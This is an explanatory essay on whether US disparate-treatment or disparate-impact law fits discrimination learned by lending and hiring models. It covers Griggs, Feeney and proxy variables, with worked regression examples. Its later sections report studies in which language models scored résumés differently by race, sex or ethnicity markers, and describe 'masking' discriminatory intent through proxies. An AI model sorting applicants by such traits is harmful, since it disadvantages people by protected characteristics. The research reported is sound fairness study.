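# Disparate Impact or Disparate Treatment: Which Standard Fits Discrimination Learned by Models

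## Intent and effects: the two standards of discrimination law

Discrimination law in the United States has two main standards. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. The law restricts the use of these traits, such as race, sex and age, in decisions. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others, when whoever uses the practice cannot justify it or could replace it with a less harmful one. British and European law makes a comparable distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Judges and legislators developed the American standards between the 1960s and the early 1990s, mostly in disputes about personnel managers and written tests. Lenders and employers now use statistical models to make many of the same decisions.

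Suppose a mortgage lender trains a model on its past loans to predict which applicants will repay. It deletes race from the data beforehand, and no one at the company wants to turn Black applicants away. The lender then uses the model and approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants. Whether the rejected applicants have a legal claim depends a good deal on which standard a court applies.

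### The statutes

Congress banned discrimination sector by sector, and three statutes matter most here. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, the Fair Housing Act covers housing, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. According to the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, the law developed this way because these sectors strongly affect the course of a life and because people had deliberately used discrimination in them to hold some groups down. The chapter adds that the law applies just as fully when a decision-maker relies on machine learning.

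| Statute | Who must comply | Main protected traits | Where the effects standard comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (1964) | Employers, employment agencies, labour unions | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | A Supreme Court decision of 1971; the statute's own text since 1991 |
| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Those who sell, let, advertise or finance homes | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, familial status | Court decisions, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 |
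| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Creditors of all kinds | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, income from public assistance | Regulation B, from 1977 to July 2026 |

A mortgage falls under both the housing statute and the credit statute. The ban in the U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020) covers "any aspect of a credit transaction" but does not expressly mention effects. The "effects test" was in Regulation B, the rules that implement the Act (National Consumer Law Center, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test with effect from 21 July 2026 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026), and opponents are challenging the removal in court (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

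### Treatment because of a trait

Title VII's central provision, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, makes it unlawful for an employer to refuse to hire, to discharge or otherwise to discriminate against an individual "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". The disparate treatment standard follows directly from those words, and requires the plaintiff to show that the employer treated them worse because of a protected trait. Since 1991, it has been enough under Title VII to show that the trait was a motivating factor, even if the employer had other reasons.

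Employers rarely write such a reason down, so courts let plaintiffs prove it by inference, often from a comparison. If a company dismisses a Black worker for theft but only suspends white workers who stole, a court may infer that race caused the difference. The company can offer another explanation, such as a large difference in the amounts stolen. The worker can then try to show that this explanation is a pretext, a cover for the real reason. Workforce statistics can support the inference, but they normally will not prove one person's case.

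Disparate treatment does not require hostility. An employer who turns women away because past figures show that women leave the job sooner has treated them worse because of sex. He cannot defend the rule as a business necessity, because in 1991 Congress barred that defence to claims of intentional discrimination. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a person of a particular sex, religion or national origin, but the exception does not cover race.

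A finding of intent also changes what a plaintiff can recover. The damages provision in the U.S. Code's *Civil Rights* chapter covers intentional discrimination in employment and expressly excludes practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

The effects standard came out of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a dispute at the Dan River power station in Draper, North Carolina. Duke Power had 95 employees there, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company confined Black employees to the Labor Department, where even the best-paid worker earned less than anyone in the four operating departments.

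When the company gave up that policy in 1965, it began requiring a high-school diploma for transfer out of the Labor Department. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to start anywhere else in the plant. That September it began letting existing employees without a diploma move to the better departments if they passed the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which measures general intelligence, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

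Thirteen of the fourteen Black employees sued. The Court of Appeals ruled for the company because it found that Duke Power had adopted the diploma and test requirements without any discriminatory purpose and had applied them alike to white and Black workers. The Supreme Court did not dispute that finding. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Court, noted as a sign of good faith that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school.

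Burger still found a violation. In North Carolina in 1960, 34 per cent of white men had completed high school, against 12 per cent of Black men. In a separate case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, 58 per cent of white candidates and 6 per cent of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. Neither pair of figures covers Duke Power's applicants, so both are weaker evidence about the plant than they look. But the lower court had already accepted that white workers did far better on the requirements, and Burger attributed the gap to race because Black residents of the state had long received an inferior education in segregated schools.

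The company had adopted the requirements without any meaningful study of how they related to job performance. A vice-president testified only that the company thought they would generally improve the quality of the workforce. Yet employees who had no diploma and had not taken the tests were doing their jobs satisfactorily and winning promotion in the departments where the requirements now applied.

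Burger concluded that good intent does not redeem procedures that operate as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to the ability to do the job. He read the Act as addressing the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them, and as requiring employers to show that a job requirement bears a manifest relationship to the work. A test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". But he also wrote that the Act does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications, that it forbids preference for any group, minority or majority, and that employers may still use tests that reasonably measure job performance.

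Belton, a scholar of employment law, ranks Griggs second only to Brown v. Board of Education, the 1954 school segregation case, in its influence on how American lawyers think about equality. Critics of Griggs argue that the words "because of" in Title VII refer to motive. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, would limit liability to practices that suggest likely intent.

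### Wards Cove and the three steps

In 1989 the Supreme Court made effects claims harder to win in Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most of the cannery workers were non-white and most of the people in other jobs were white. The Court of Appeals had let the workers establish their initial case on those figures alone. The Supreme Court rejected this, reasoning that employers who faced liability for imbalances alone would resort to quotas, and required plaintiffs to isolate the specific practice that had caused the disparity. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, an employer now had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the burden of persuading the court stayed with the plaintiff throughout.

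Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time. It shifted the burden of persuasion on business necessity to the employer. It kept the rule that plaintiffs must identify a particular practice, with one exception for processes that no one can take apart. A claim now runs in three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the employer uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact. If the elements of the decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the plaintiff may treat the whole process as one practice.
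2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that there is an alternative practice with less disparate impact, which would also serve the employer's needs, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The plaintiff does not have to prove at any step why the employer chose the practice. Courts and agencies have used a similar sequence in housing and credit, with a legitimate business need in place of job-relatedness.

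Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity". For the alternative practice, it referred courts to the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Wards Cove decision. Anyone asking how good an alternative must be, or what counts as a refusal, therefore has to consult older cases about paper tests and height requirements.

### Purpose under the Constitution

The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds governments, and it has no effects standard. In Washington v. Davis (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C. police force challenged a written test of verbal ability that Black candidates failed far more often than white candidates. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that a neutral law is not invalid simply because it affects a greater proportion of one race than of another. Challengers must trace the law to a racially discriminatory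 purpose. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Court wrote that the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees "equal laws, not equal results".

Liability for effects therefore exists only where a statute, or a regulation issued under one, creates it. If a city used the mortgage lender's model to award housing grants, rejected applicants could not win a constitutional claim based on the gap in approvals alone. They would have to prove that the city intended to discriminate, or sue under a statute that covers the grants and imposes liability for effects.

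### Measuring the gap

The first of the three steps requires measuring the disparity, which is the difference between two groups' selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. Suppose the mortgage lender approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 180 of 400 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60 and 45 per cent, so the disparity is 15 percentage points.

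Federal agencies that police hiring usually start from a ratio instead. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, they generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Lawyers call this the four-fifths rule. Applied by analogy to the lender, it gives

45% ÷ 60% = 0.75,

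which is below 0.8. To reach the line the lender would have had to approve 48 per cent of its Black applicants, or 192 people, 12 more than it did. The diploma figures in Griggs give a ratio of about 0.35 and the test figures one of about 0.10.

The rule is a rough guide for enforcement and does not appear in Title VII. The ratio also depends on overall approval rates. A lender that approves 95 per cent of white applicants and 80 per cent of Black applicants has the same 15-point disparity, but its ratio is 0.84, so it passes. In a small pool, one or two decisions can move the ratio across the threshold, so courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap.

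### What changes when a model decides

The lender builds its model from records of past loans. Each record has features, the facts used for prediction (income, debts, years in the current job), and a target, the outcome to predict, such as whether the borrower fell behind within two years. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, the computer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default. Training is the search for the weights that bring these probabilities as close as possible to the actual outcomes across all the records. The lender then tests the model on held-out data, records it kept out of training, to estimate how well the model will do on new people. Finally, it sets a cut-off and approves everyone whose predicted risk falls below it. Larger models have far more weights and combine features in ways that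 are hard to interpret, but the procedure is much the same.

People at the lender choose the records, the features, the target and the cut-off, but not the weights. If some of the features carry information about race, the weights can sort applicants partly by race even though race is not itself a feature.

This makes a disparate treatment claim awkward, because the rejected applicants can point neither to a loan officer who held their race against them nor to a rule that mentions it. Disparate impact looks more promising because, as at Dan River, there is a neutral requirement, no ill will and a large gap. But Duke Power lost because it had never checked whether a diploma or a test score was related to the work, whereas the lender selected its model for predicting repayment and can show a court the held-out results. This leaves open which of the two standards covers a disparity that a model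 learned.

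## How a model rebuilds a protected trait from other data

Suppose a mortgage lender deletes race from its records before training a model. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, or blindness, and few researchers favour it, according to *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022). Deletion guarantees that two applicants whose files differ only in race get the same score. But the rest of the file remains, and in a segregated city an address alone carries a lot of information about race. The usual term for this is redundant encoding, meaning that the data encode the trait in several places and the lender has deleted only the explicit record.

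### Why deletion fails

Suppose that Black borrowers in the lender's records repaid less often than white borrowers with the same income and debts, because their families had smaller savings to fall back on, which the lender never recorded. Suppose also that Black borrowers more often lived in certain districts. Loans in those districts then defaulted more often, even if the district itself had no effect on anyone's repayment. Training therefore gives those districts a negative weight. The computer does this without estimating anyone's race, and nobody at the lender has to know that district and race are connected.

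A feature or combination of features is a proxy for a protected trait if it carries information about that trait. Some combinations are much more informative than their parts. In Tschantz's example, the language a person speaks at home is a far better guide to whether they are an immigrant when the country they live in is also known. Models that only add up weighted features miss some of these combinations, but more flexible models can find them.

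Removing the obvious proxies along with the protected trait does not stop a model from inferring the trait. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, give the example of an insurer that is barred from using genetic test results and also drops family medical history. Television habits, spending and location data can still carry some of the same information, and the model will learn to use them if that improves its predictions.

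### The omitted-variable result

Economists know this effect as omitted-variable bias, and for a simple model they can calculate it exactly. Let *y* be 1 if a borrower repaid and 0 if not. Let *a* be the trait, 1 for Black borrowers and 0 for white borrowers, and let *x* be 1 for anyone who lives in the districts in question. Leaving out constants, suppose that

*y* = β*x* + γ*a* + *e*.

Here β is the district's own effect on repayment, γ is the difference that goes with race among people in the same kind of district, and *e* is everything else, which is unrelated to *x* and *a*. The district also predicts race, with slope δ:

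*a* = δ*x* + *u*,

where *u* is the part of the trait that the district cannot predict. Now delete *a* from the data. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*y* = (β + γδ)*x* + (γ*u* + *e*).

Nothing in the last bracket is related to *x*, so regressing repayment on district alone gives district a weight of β + γδ. The β term is what district predicts in its own right, and the γδ term is the effect of the missing trait that the regression attributes to district.

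If β = 0, γ = −0.2 and δ = 0.6, the district's weight is 0 + (−0.2 × 0.6) = −0.12. The district has no predictive power of its own and gets a negative weight only because it stands in for race.

A small set of records gives the same result. Of the 100 borrowers inside the districts, 70 are Black, compared with 10 of the 100 outside, so δ is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Both inside and outside the districts, 90 per cent of white borrowers and 70 per cent of Black borrowers repay. The overall repayment rate is therefore 76 per cent inside the districts and 88 per cent outside, a difference of 12 percentage points.

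The model predicts 76 per cent for everyone inside, including white residents, whose actual rate is 90 per cent. It predicts 88 per cent for the ten Black borrowers outside, whose actual rate is 70 per cent. Its average prediction is 77.5 per cent for Black borrowers and 85 per cent for white borrowers, so this one feature reproduces 7.5 points of the 20-point difference that the lender tried to exclude. Features that together predicted race almost perfectly could reproduce nearly all of it.

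Suppose the district also has a small effect of its own, perhaps because homes there flood more often and repairs strain everyone's budget. With β = −0.05, the weight becomes −0.05 − 0.12 = −0.17. About 70 per cent of that weight comes from race, but the finished model contains only the total, not the two parts.

### Four sources of disparity

A disparity between Black and white applicants can come from either kind of proxy or from two other sources. Legal tests treat these four sources differently, so it helps to distinguish them.

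| Source | Example at the lender | The feature's weight once race is added to the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Pure proxy | The district has no effect on repayment but tracks race | Goes from −0.12 to 0 |
| Mixed proxy | The district has some effect and also tracks race | Goes from −0.17 to −0.05 |
| Biased target | Staff recorded late payments more strictly against Black borrowers | Depends on how the bias got into the records |
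| Difference in base rates | Heavy debts make repayment harder for everyone, and more Black applicants have them | Stays the same |

A base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs. In the last row, the two groups repay at different rates because of something the lender has measured that affects anyone who has it. Suppose *x* marks heavy debts instead of districts, with the same head counts as before, and heavy debts lower repayment by 12 points for Black and white borrowers alike. Then β = −0.12 and γ = 0. The weight and the 7.5-point difference in average scores are the same as before, so anyone who saw only the finished model and its decisions could not tell this case from the pure proxy. Telling them apart requires running the regression again with race included, and a lender that relies on unawareness may not have data on race.

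The biased target is harder to detect because the regression is fitted to the recorded outcomes as if they were accurate. If staff were stricter with Black borrowers everywhere, γ measures that strictness, and district becomes a proxy for it, as it would for a real difference. If staff were stricter with everyone in certain districts, the bias ends up in β, and adding race to the regression will not remove it.

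The best-known case is Amazon's abandoned résumé-screening tool. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the tool learned from past hiring dominated by men and marked down terms and experiences more common among women. Parole boards face a milder version of this problem, because they want to know who will reoffend but can only record who is convicted again. When the outcome a model is trained to predict is itself biased, predicting it accurately is a weak defence.

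### Which proxies count as proxy discrimination

Prince and Schwarcz use the term "proxy discrimination" only for a neutral practice that is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of its link to the protected trait. This definition covers pure and mixed proxies but not heavy debts.

They illustrate the distinction with a life insurer that uses a model to charge members of a Facebook group more. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, and it would probably stop predicting claims if the model already included genetic risk. The insurer is therefore discriminating by proxy on genetic information. It is probably not discriminating by proxy on race, even though most of the people who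 pay more may be Black, because membership would predict claims just as well if the model included race.

Intent is irrelevant under this definition. Banks that refused to serve Black neighbourhoods in the mid-twentieth century, known as redlining, chose geography because it tracked race. A lender whose model finds the same pattern may know only that the model predicts well. Prince and Schwarcz treat the redlining banks as a case of disparate treatment and the unwitting lender as a special case of disparate impact.

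How long the problem lasts depends on why the trait predicts the outcome. Sometimes the trait causes the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does, and it will stay predictive however much other data the model has. In other cases the trait stands in for something that nobody can yet measure well. Young women have fewer car accidents than young men partly because they drive more carefully, and insurers have only recently begun to record driving with sensors. Prince and Schwarcz consider proxy discrimination inevitable in both cases if the law forbids using the trait and the model has enough other data.

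They are less pessimistic about traits that predict an outcome only because the data lack a measurable fact. An employer that needs tall workers but has no data on height may end up with a model that relies on proxies for sex, and recording height would stop this. Likewise, if the lender began to record savings, much of the weight its model puts on the district should disappear. But a trait rarely predicts an outcome for only one reason. Sex predicts life expectancy partly through hormones, partly through social roles that are hard to measure, and partly through smoking and other habits that an insurer could ask about.

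Tschantz compared the definitions in earlier work and broke them down into seven elements. Each is a possible relation between a proxy, the protected trait and the model's output.

| Element | When it is present |
|---|---|
| Capacity | The proxy can predict the trait |
| Use | The proxy affects the model's output |
| Target unused | The model does not use the trait itself |
| Bottom-line impact | The decisions end up associated with the trait |
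| Consequential use | Using the proxy produces that association |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the proxy because it predicts the trait |
| Substitution | The model uses the proxy because the trait is not available |

In this table, "target" means the trait that the proxy stands in for, not the outcome that the model predicts. Prince and Schwarcz's definition corresponds to capacity-induced use. Under its policy on when to bring a disparate impact case, the EEOC looks for capacity, use and bottom-line impact. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) gives a formal test for whether a program uses a proxy and treats whether that use is acceptable as a separate moral judgement. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) keeps only capacity and use, for an argument about direct discrimination.

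Capacity alone is a very weak condition, because almost any interesting feature correlates with race to some degree. The correlation also changes with the population, so a feature might track race in Atlanta but not in Georgia as a whole. An auditor who looked hard enough could call nearly every feature in the file a proxy, and a rule that banned every weak proxy would forbid almost all classification. Tschantz also points out that a test for the sickle-cell gene is associated with race, yet it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. Tschantz finds no set of elements that is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination, and concludes that the case for using the term gets stronger as more elements are present and each becomes more pronounced.

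The district and heavy debts differ in whether the model uses them because they can stand in for the protected trait. The omitted-variable result suggests that an auditor can test for this by training the model with and without the trait and checking whether the weight on the suspected proxy shrinks when the trait is included. Prince and Schwarcz cite a study, co-written by Schwarcz, that found no sign of credit scores standing in for income at one car insurer.

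An auditor cannot use this test to determine which of two equally informative features is a proxy for the other. Some training methods split the weight evenly between them, and others give it all to one, more or less arbitrarily. The auditor therefore needs outside knowledge to decide.

### Race in medical images

Researchers have to measure how much information about a trait remains after they delete the trait from the data, and a surprising early result came from radiology. Radiologists generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using several public and private collections of images.

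The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on x-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they still performed well on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data.

The researchers then tested whether other patient traits could explain the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and breast density together with age reached 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Cutting the image down to one-ninth of its area usually made almost no difference, and some information about race survived even at a resolution of four by four pixels. The signal was spread throughout the image, so a hospital could not remove it by cropping.

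The researchers trained these networks to predict race. Their experiment is strong evidence that a network can do this, but it doesn't show whether a model trained to detect disease uses race. An experiment in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* comes closer to testing that. Researchers trained models only to detect diseases, froze the internal features the models had learned, and then trained a new final layer on those features to predict race, sex and age. The features held substantial information about all three. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a similar method predicted these traits from 480 chest x-rays better than three experienced radiologists did.

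A model can encode information without using it in its diagnoses. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) observe in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it remains unclear how to establish whether a model uses what it encodes. Models also can't reliably recover race from every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately but race much less well, and that race prediction held up poorly at other institutions. Their limited success in predicting race seemed to come from known differences between the patient groups.

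### Sex and ethnicity in anonymised text

Employers and lenders handle a lot of text, and in 2026 several groups tested how much text still reveals after anonymisation. Leininger and colleagues started with 30 real job-seekers' profiles that contained no names, ages or other personal details. They paired each profile with 40 names, male and female, German and Turkish, and had language models write a German résumé for each pair. Then they removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. They trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression on word frequencies, to guess which kind of name had been attached to each résumé, and tested it on profiles it had not seen.

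Classifiers predicted sex with an AUC of 0.900 on résumés written by ChatGPT, 0.915 on those by Gemini and 0.754 on those by a smaller open model, Qwen 3 8B. The classifier for the ChatGPT résumés needed only about five words on average. The most predictive was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which all three models used more often for women. ChatGPT tended to write *Fachmann* for men. The researchers had merged that word with its feminine form, but the choice between *Fachkraft* and the merged term still indicated sex. The classifiers could barely predict ethnicity, with AUCs between 0.499 and 0.540 for the same three models.

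Because the qualifications were identical, the classifier could use only differences in wording. Models that had been given the name produced that wording, so the result applies most directly to résumés that applicants or recruiters write with AI. Résumés that people write themselves could reveal more or less. Leininger and colleagues also caution that biased screening requires recoverable information, but its presence does not prove that screening is biased.

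Hobbies and languages on a résumé can reveal far more about a person's ethnicity and sex than word choice can. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one of four ethnic groups and one sex. Language models then guessed the ethnicity and sex, with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for sex. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model identifies more of a group's members and mislabels fewer other people as members.

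For one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers also added the clues one type at a time. Languages were enough to identify ethnicity. For sex, F1 started at 0.47 and did not change when they added languages. It rose to 0.77 with activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Several types of clue contributed to this rise, as is typical of redundant encoding. But Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical markers, so these scores are probably higher than they would be for ordinary résumés.

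*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) removed everything that users had explicitly disclosed about themselves from their chat histories, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to guess their sex, country and age. The model reached an F1 of 0.76 for sex and 0.86 for country, compared with 0.52 and 0.26 for always guessing the most common answer. For at least half of the users, the first 5 per cent of the conversation history was enough to identify either trait. The F1 for age was lower, at 0.51.

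High accuracy can also overstate how well a model infers a trait when most of the sample belongs to one group. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed people's race from their posts with 79 per cent accuracy. But 79 per cent of the panel was white, so a program that always answered "white" would have done as well. Claude correctly identified 96 per cent of the white panel members and did about as well as chance on every other group.

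### From recovery to decisions

Many hiring experiments test whether a model acts on a protected trait, but not whether it can recover that trait from other data. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, drawing work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions. They gave each résumé a random name that signalled race and sex, and had GPT-3.5 score it from 0 to 100. Because they assigned names independently of qualifications, any systematic difference in scores between groups had to come from the names.

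Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, white women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. These gaps are small but matter near a cut-off. An employer that hired everyone scoring at least 80 would take about 35 per cent of candidates. Black women would then be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired than comparable white men, white women 1.4 percentage points more likely and Black men 1.4 percentage points less likely. The researchers later repeated the test with four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all five models favoured women and most gave Black men lower scores.

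The names signalled race and sex, so these models did not have to infer them from other data. The experiment is good evidence that the models responded to race and sex when a résumé signalled them, but it does not show whether they would do so if an employer removed the names. The direction of the effect is also unsettled. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured non-white candidates and women, and suspect that developers' attempts to correct bias caused this.

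Tan and colleagues used the same nameless résumés to test both whether models could recover protected traits and how they made decisions. They had 18 language models compare each version with the original, which listed no languages or hobbies, and also score every version separately. In the comparisons, the win rates of the highest and lowest groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Résumés with Chinese or white markers generally did better than those with Malay or Indian markers.

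The models clearly used the markers, since nothing else differed between the versions. It is less certain that they did so because the markers are linked to ethnicity or sex. A robotics club suggests technical skill as well as a male applicant, and an employer might reasonably value that skill. Tan and colleagues answer that the groups ranked in much the same order in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. They also compared résumés that differed only in the languages listed. None of the jobs required a particular language, yet the résumé with the Chinese-associated language won most often in all four models they tested.

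## Whether a learned proxy can amount to intentional discrimination

The mortgage lender's model gives certain districts a negative weight because living there predicts race, though nobody at the lender wanted that. If a court still called this disparate treatment, the lender could not defend it as a business necessity, and an employer in a similar case could owe damages that Title VII does not allow for disparate impact claims. The distinction has mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump announced that his administration would eliminate disparate impact liability (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *When Machines Discriminate*, 2026).

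*Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination* (Páez, 2021) divides disparate treatment into acting with intent to discriminate and formally classifying people by a trait, whatever the reason. Under the Supreme Court's decision in Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), plaintiffs can also frame a claim by asking whether the outcome would have changed if the person's trait had been different.

### Bad motives and masking

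If a manager at the lender wants fewer Black borrowers and tells a developer to include district for that reason, this is disparate treatment, even though the feature is neutral. The Supreme Court discussed this issue in Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins (1993), about a company that dismissed a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension rights became permanent. Those rights depended on years of service, which the Court treated as distinct from age, so dismissing him to save on the pension was not in itself age discrimination. But the Court left open the case of an employer who targets workers close to gaining permanent pension rights because it assumes they are older.

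In legal writing on data mining, "masking" means deliberately using neutral data to hide a discriminatory motive. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) describes several ways to do this besides choosing proxies. A developer can skew data collection, mislabel examples on purpose, or leave the model too few features to tell applicants apart properly, and the results look the same as those of an honest mistake.

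Páez thinks proving masking is difficult, if not impossible, because employers can deny knowing about the proxy and vendors rarely disclose how they built their models. That seems too pessimistic when several people are involved. Companies keep messages, code histories and old versions of models, and a court can order them to hand these over. If the developer added district to the model the day after the manager's message, the plaintiff has better evidence than most people turned away by a prejudiced loan officer. Masking is much harder to prove when a developer acts alone and writes nothing down.

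A discriminatory motive can also enter through the training data. On Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, a review of Barocas and Selbst's article describes an admissions program at St George's Hospital, a London medical school. The program reproduced the admissions staff's evaluations with 90 to 95 per cent fidelity. The staff's past decisions had been racist and sexist, and the program repeated the pattern.

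American courts sometimes hold an employer liable when a biased subordinate influences an unbiased boss's decision. Under Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), the subordinate must have acted out of bias, intended the harm and helped to cause it. Staff who rejected applicants years ago did not intend to harm people who had yet to apply, so a plaintiff relying on this doctrine would have to persuade a court to extend it.

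### Feeney and knowledge after an audit

If no manager intended to discriminate, the plaintiff has to argue from what the lender knew. The main obstacle is Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979). Massachusetts ranked all qualified veterans ahead of other candidates for civil service jobs, and more than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, got the second-highest mark in one examination but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans.

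In Feeney, the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans because it did not think the legislators had wanted to keep women out of many good jobs, though they must have known the preference would do so. The Court wrote that a discriminatory purpose means the decision-maker "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Feeney was a constitutional case, but lower courts often use the same test for statutory claims.

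Páez cites tort law's broader definition of intent, under which people intend a result if they aim at it or act knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. By this definition, a lender that keeps its model after an audit reveals a 15-point disparity intends the disparity in next year's loans. Under Feeney, the lender does not intend the disparity if it keeps the model for its accuracy. But Feeney's test covers a course of action that is "reaffirmed," so keeping the model counts as a new decision, and the lender cannot argue that it made its only choice before the audit.

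Much depends on what the audit found. If it reported only selection rates, the lender can say that it kept using the model in spite of them. But if the auditor retrained the model with race included and the district's weight fell to zero, the lender now knows that district is useful only as a stand-in for race. If it keeps district for accuracy, it is supposing a correlation between district and race and acting on it, much like the employer the Court imagined in Hazen Paper. The lender may sincerely regret the harm to Black applicants, and a strict reading of Feeney would then protect it. However, its case differs from Feeney, where the Massachusetts legislators wanted to reward military service, because the lender wants the information about race that district provides.

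An audit might also find an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. In Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody (1975), the Supreme Court wrote that the existence of a less harmful alternative would be evidence that an employer was using its tests as a pretext. Such evidence is not conclusive, since the lender might refuse to switch because of the cost, or because it fears a lawsuit from white applicants like the one in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009).

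Companies sometimes drop a predictor because it tracks race. Harned and Wallach (2020), in *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines*, recount that in 2012 Xerox used a hiring model from the vendor Evolv. One of the best predictors of how long a new employee would stay was the distance from home to the office. Xerox realised that distance also tracked race and withheld it from the system. If Xerox had kept using it, a plaintiff would have struggled to prove intent, since a long commute could plausibly make anyone quit.

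If knowledge alone created liability, companies would have a reason not to audit. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor whose work Páez discusses, would count an employer's failure to audit and correct its hiring system as initial evidence of discriminatory intent, which the employer would then have to rebut. Her proposal would remove that reason, but it is hard to reconcile with Feeney, because an employer that never learned of an effect can hardly have acted because of it.

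### Explicit classification and Manhart

In Ferrill v. Parker Group (1999), a federal appeals court held a telemarketing firm liable for assigning Black employees to call Black voters and white employees to call white voters, even though there was no proof of hostility.

*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) argues that a good purpose does not make an explicit classification lawful under Title VII. It gives the example of a city whose written test predicts success well for white candidates but not for others, while its field test does the opposite. The city might want to weight the written test at 75% and the field test at 25% for white candidates, and reverse those weights for everyone else. This weighting would probably make the city's predictions more accurate, but it would still be unlawful.

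Evidence of disparate treatment can be unusually good when race is one of a model's features. Harned and Wallach point out that people rarely admit to considering race, but anyone with access to a model's internals can look for the weight on race, unless the model is too complex to interpret or trade-secret law keeps it hidden. Race does not have to be the sole basis of the decision, but they conclude that a model without race as a feature appears safe from disparate treatment claims, even if it relies on proxies.

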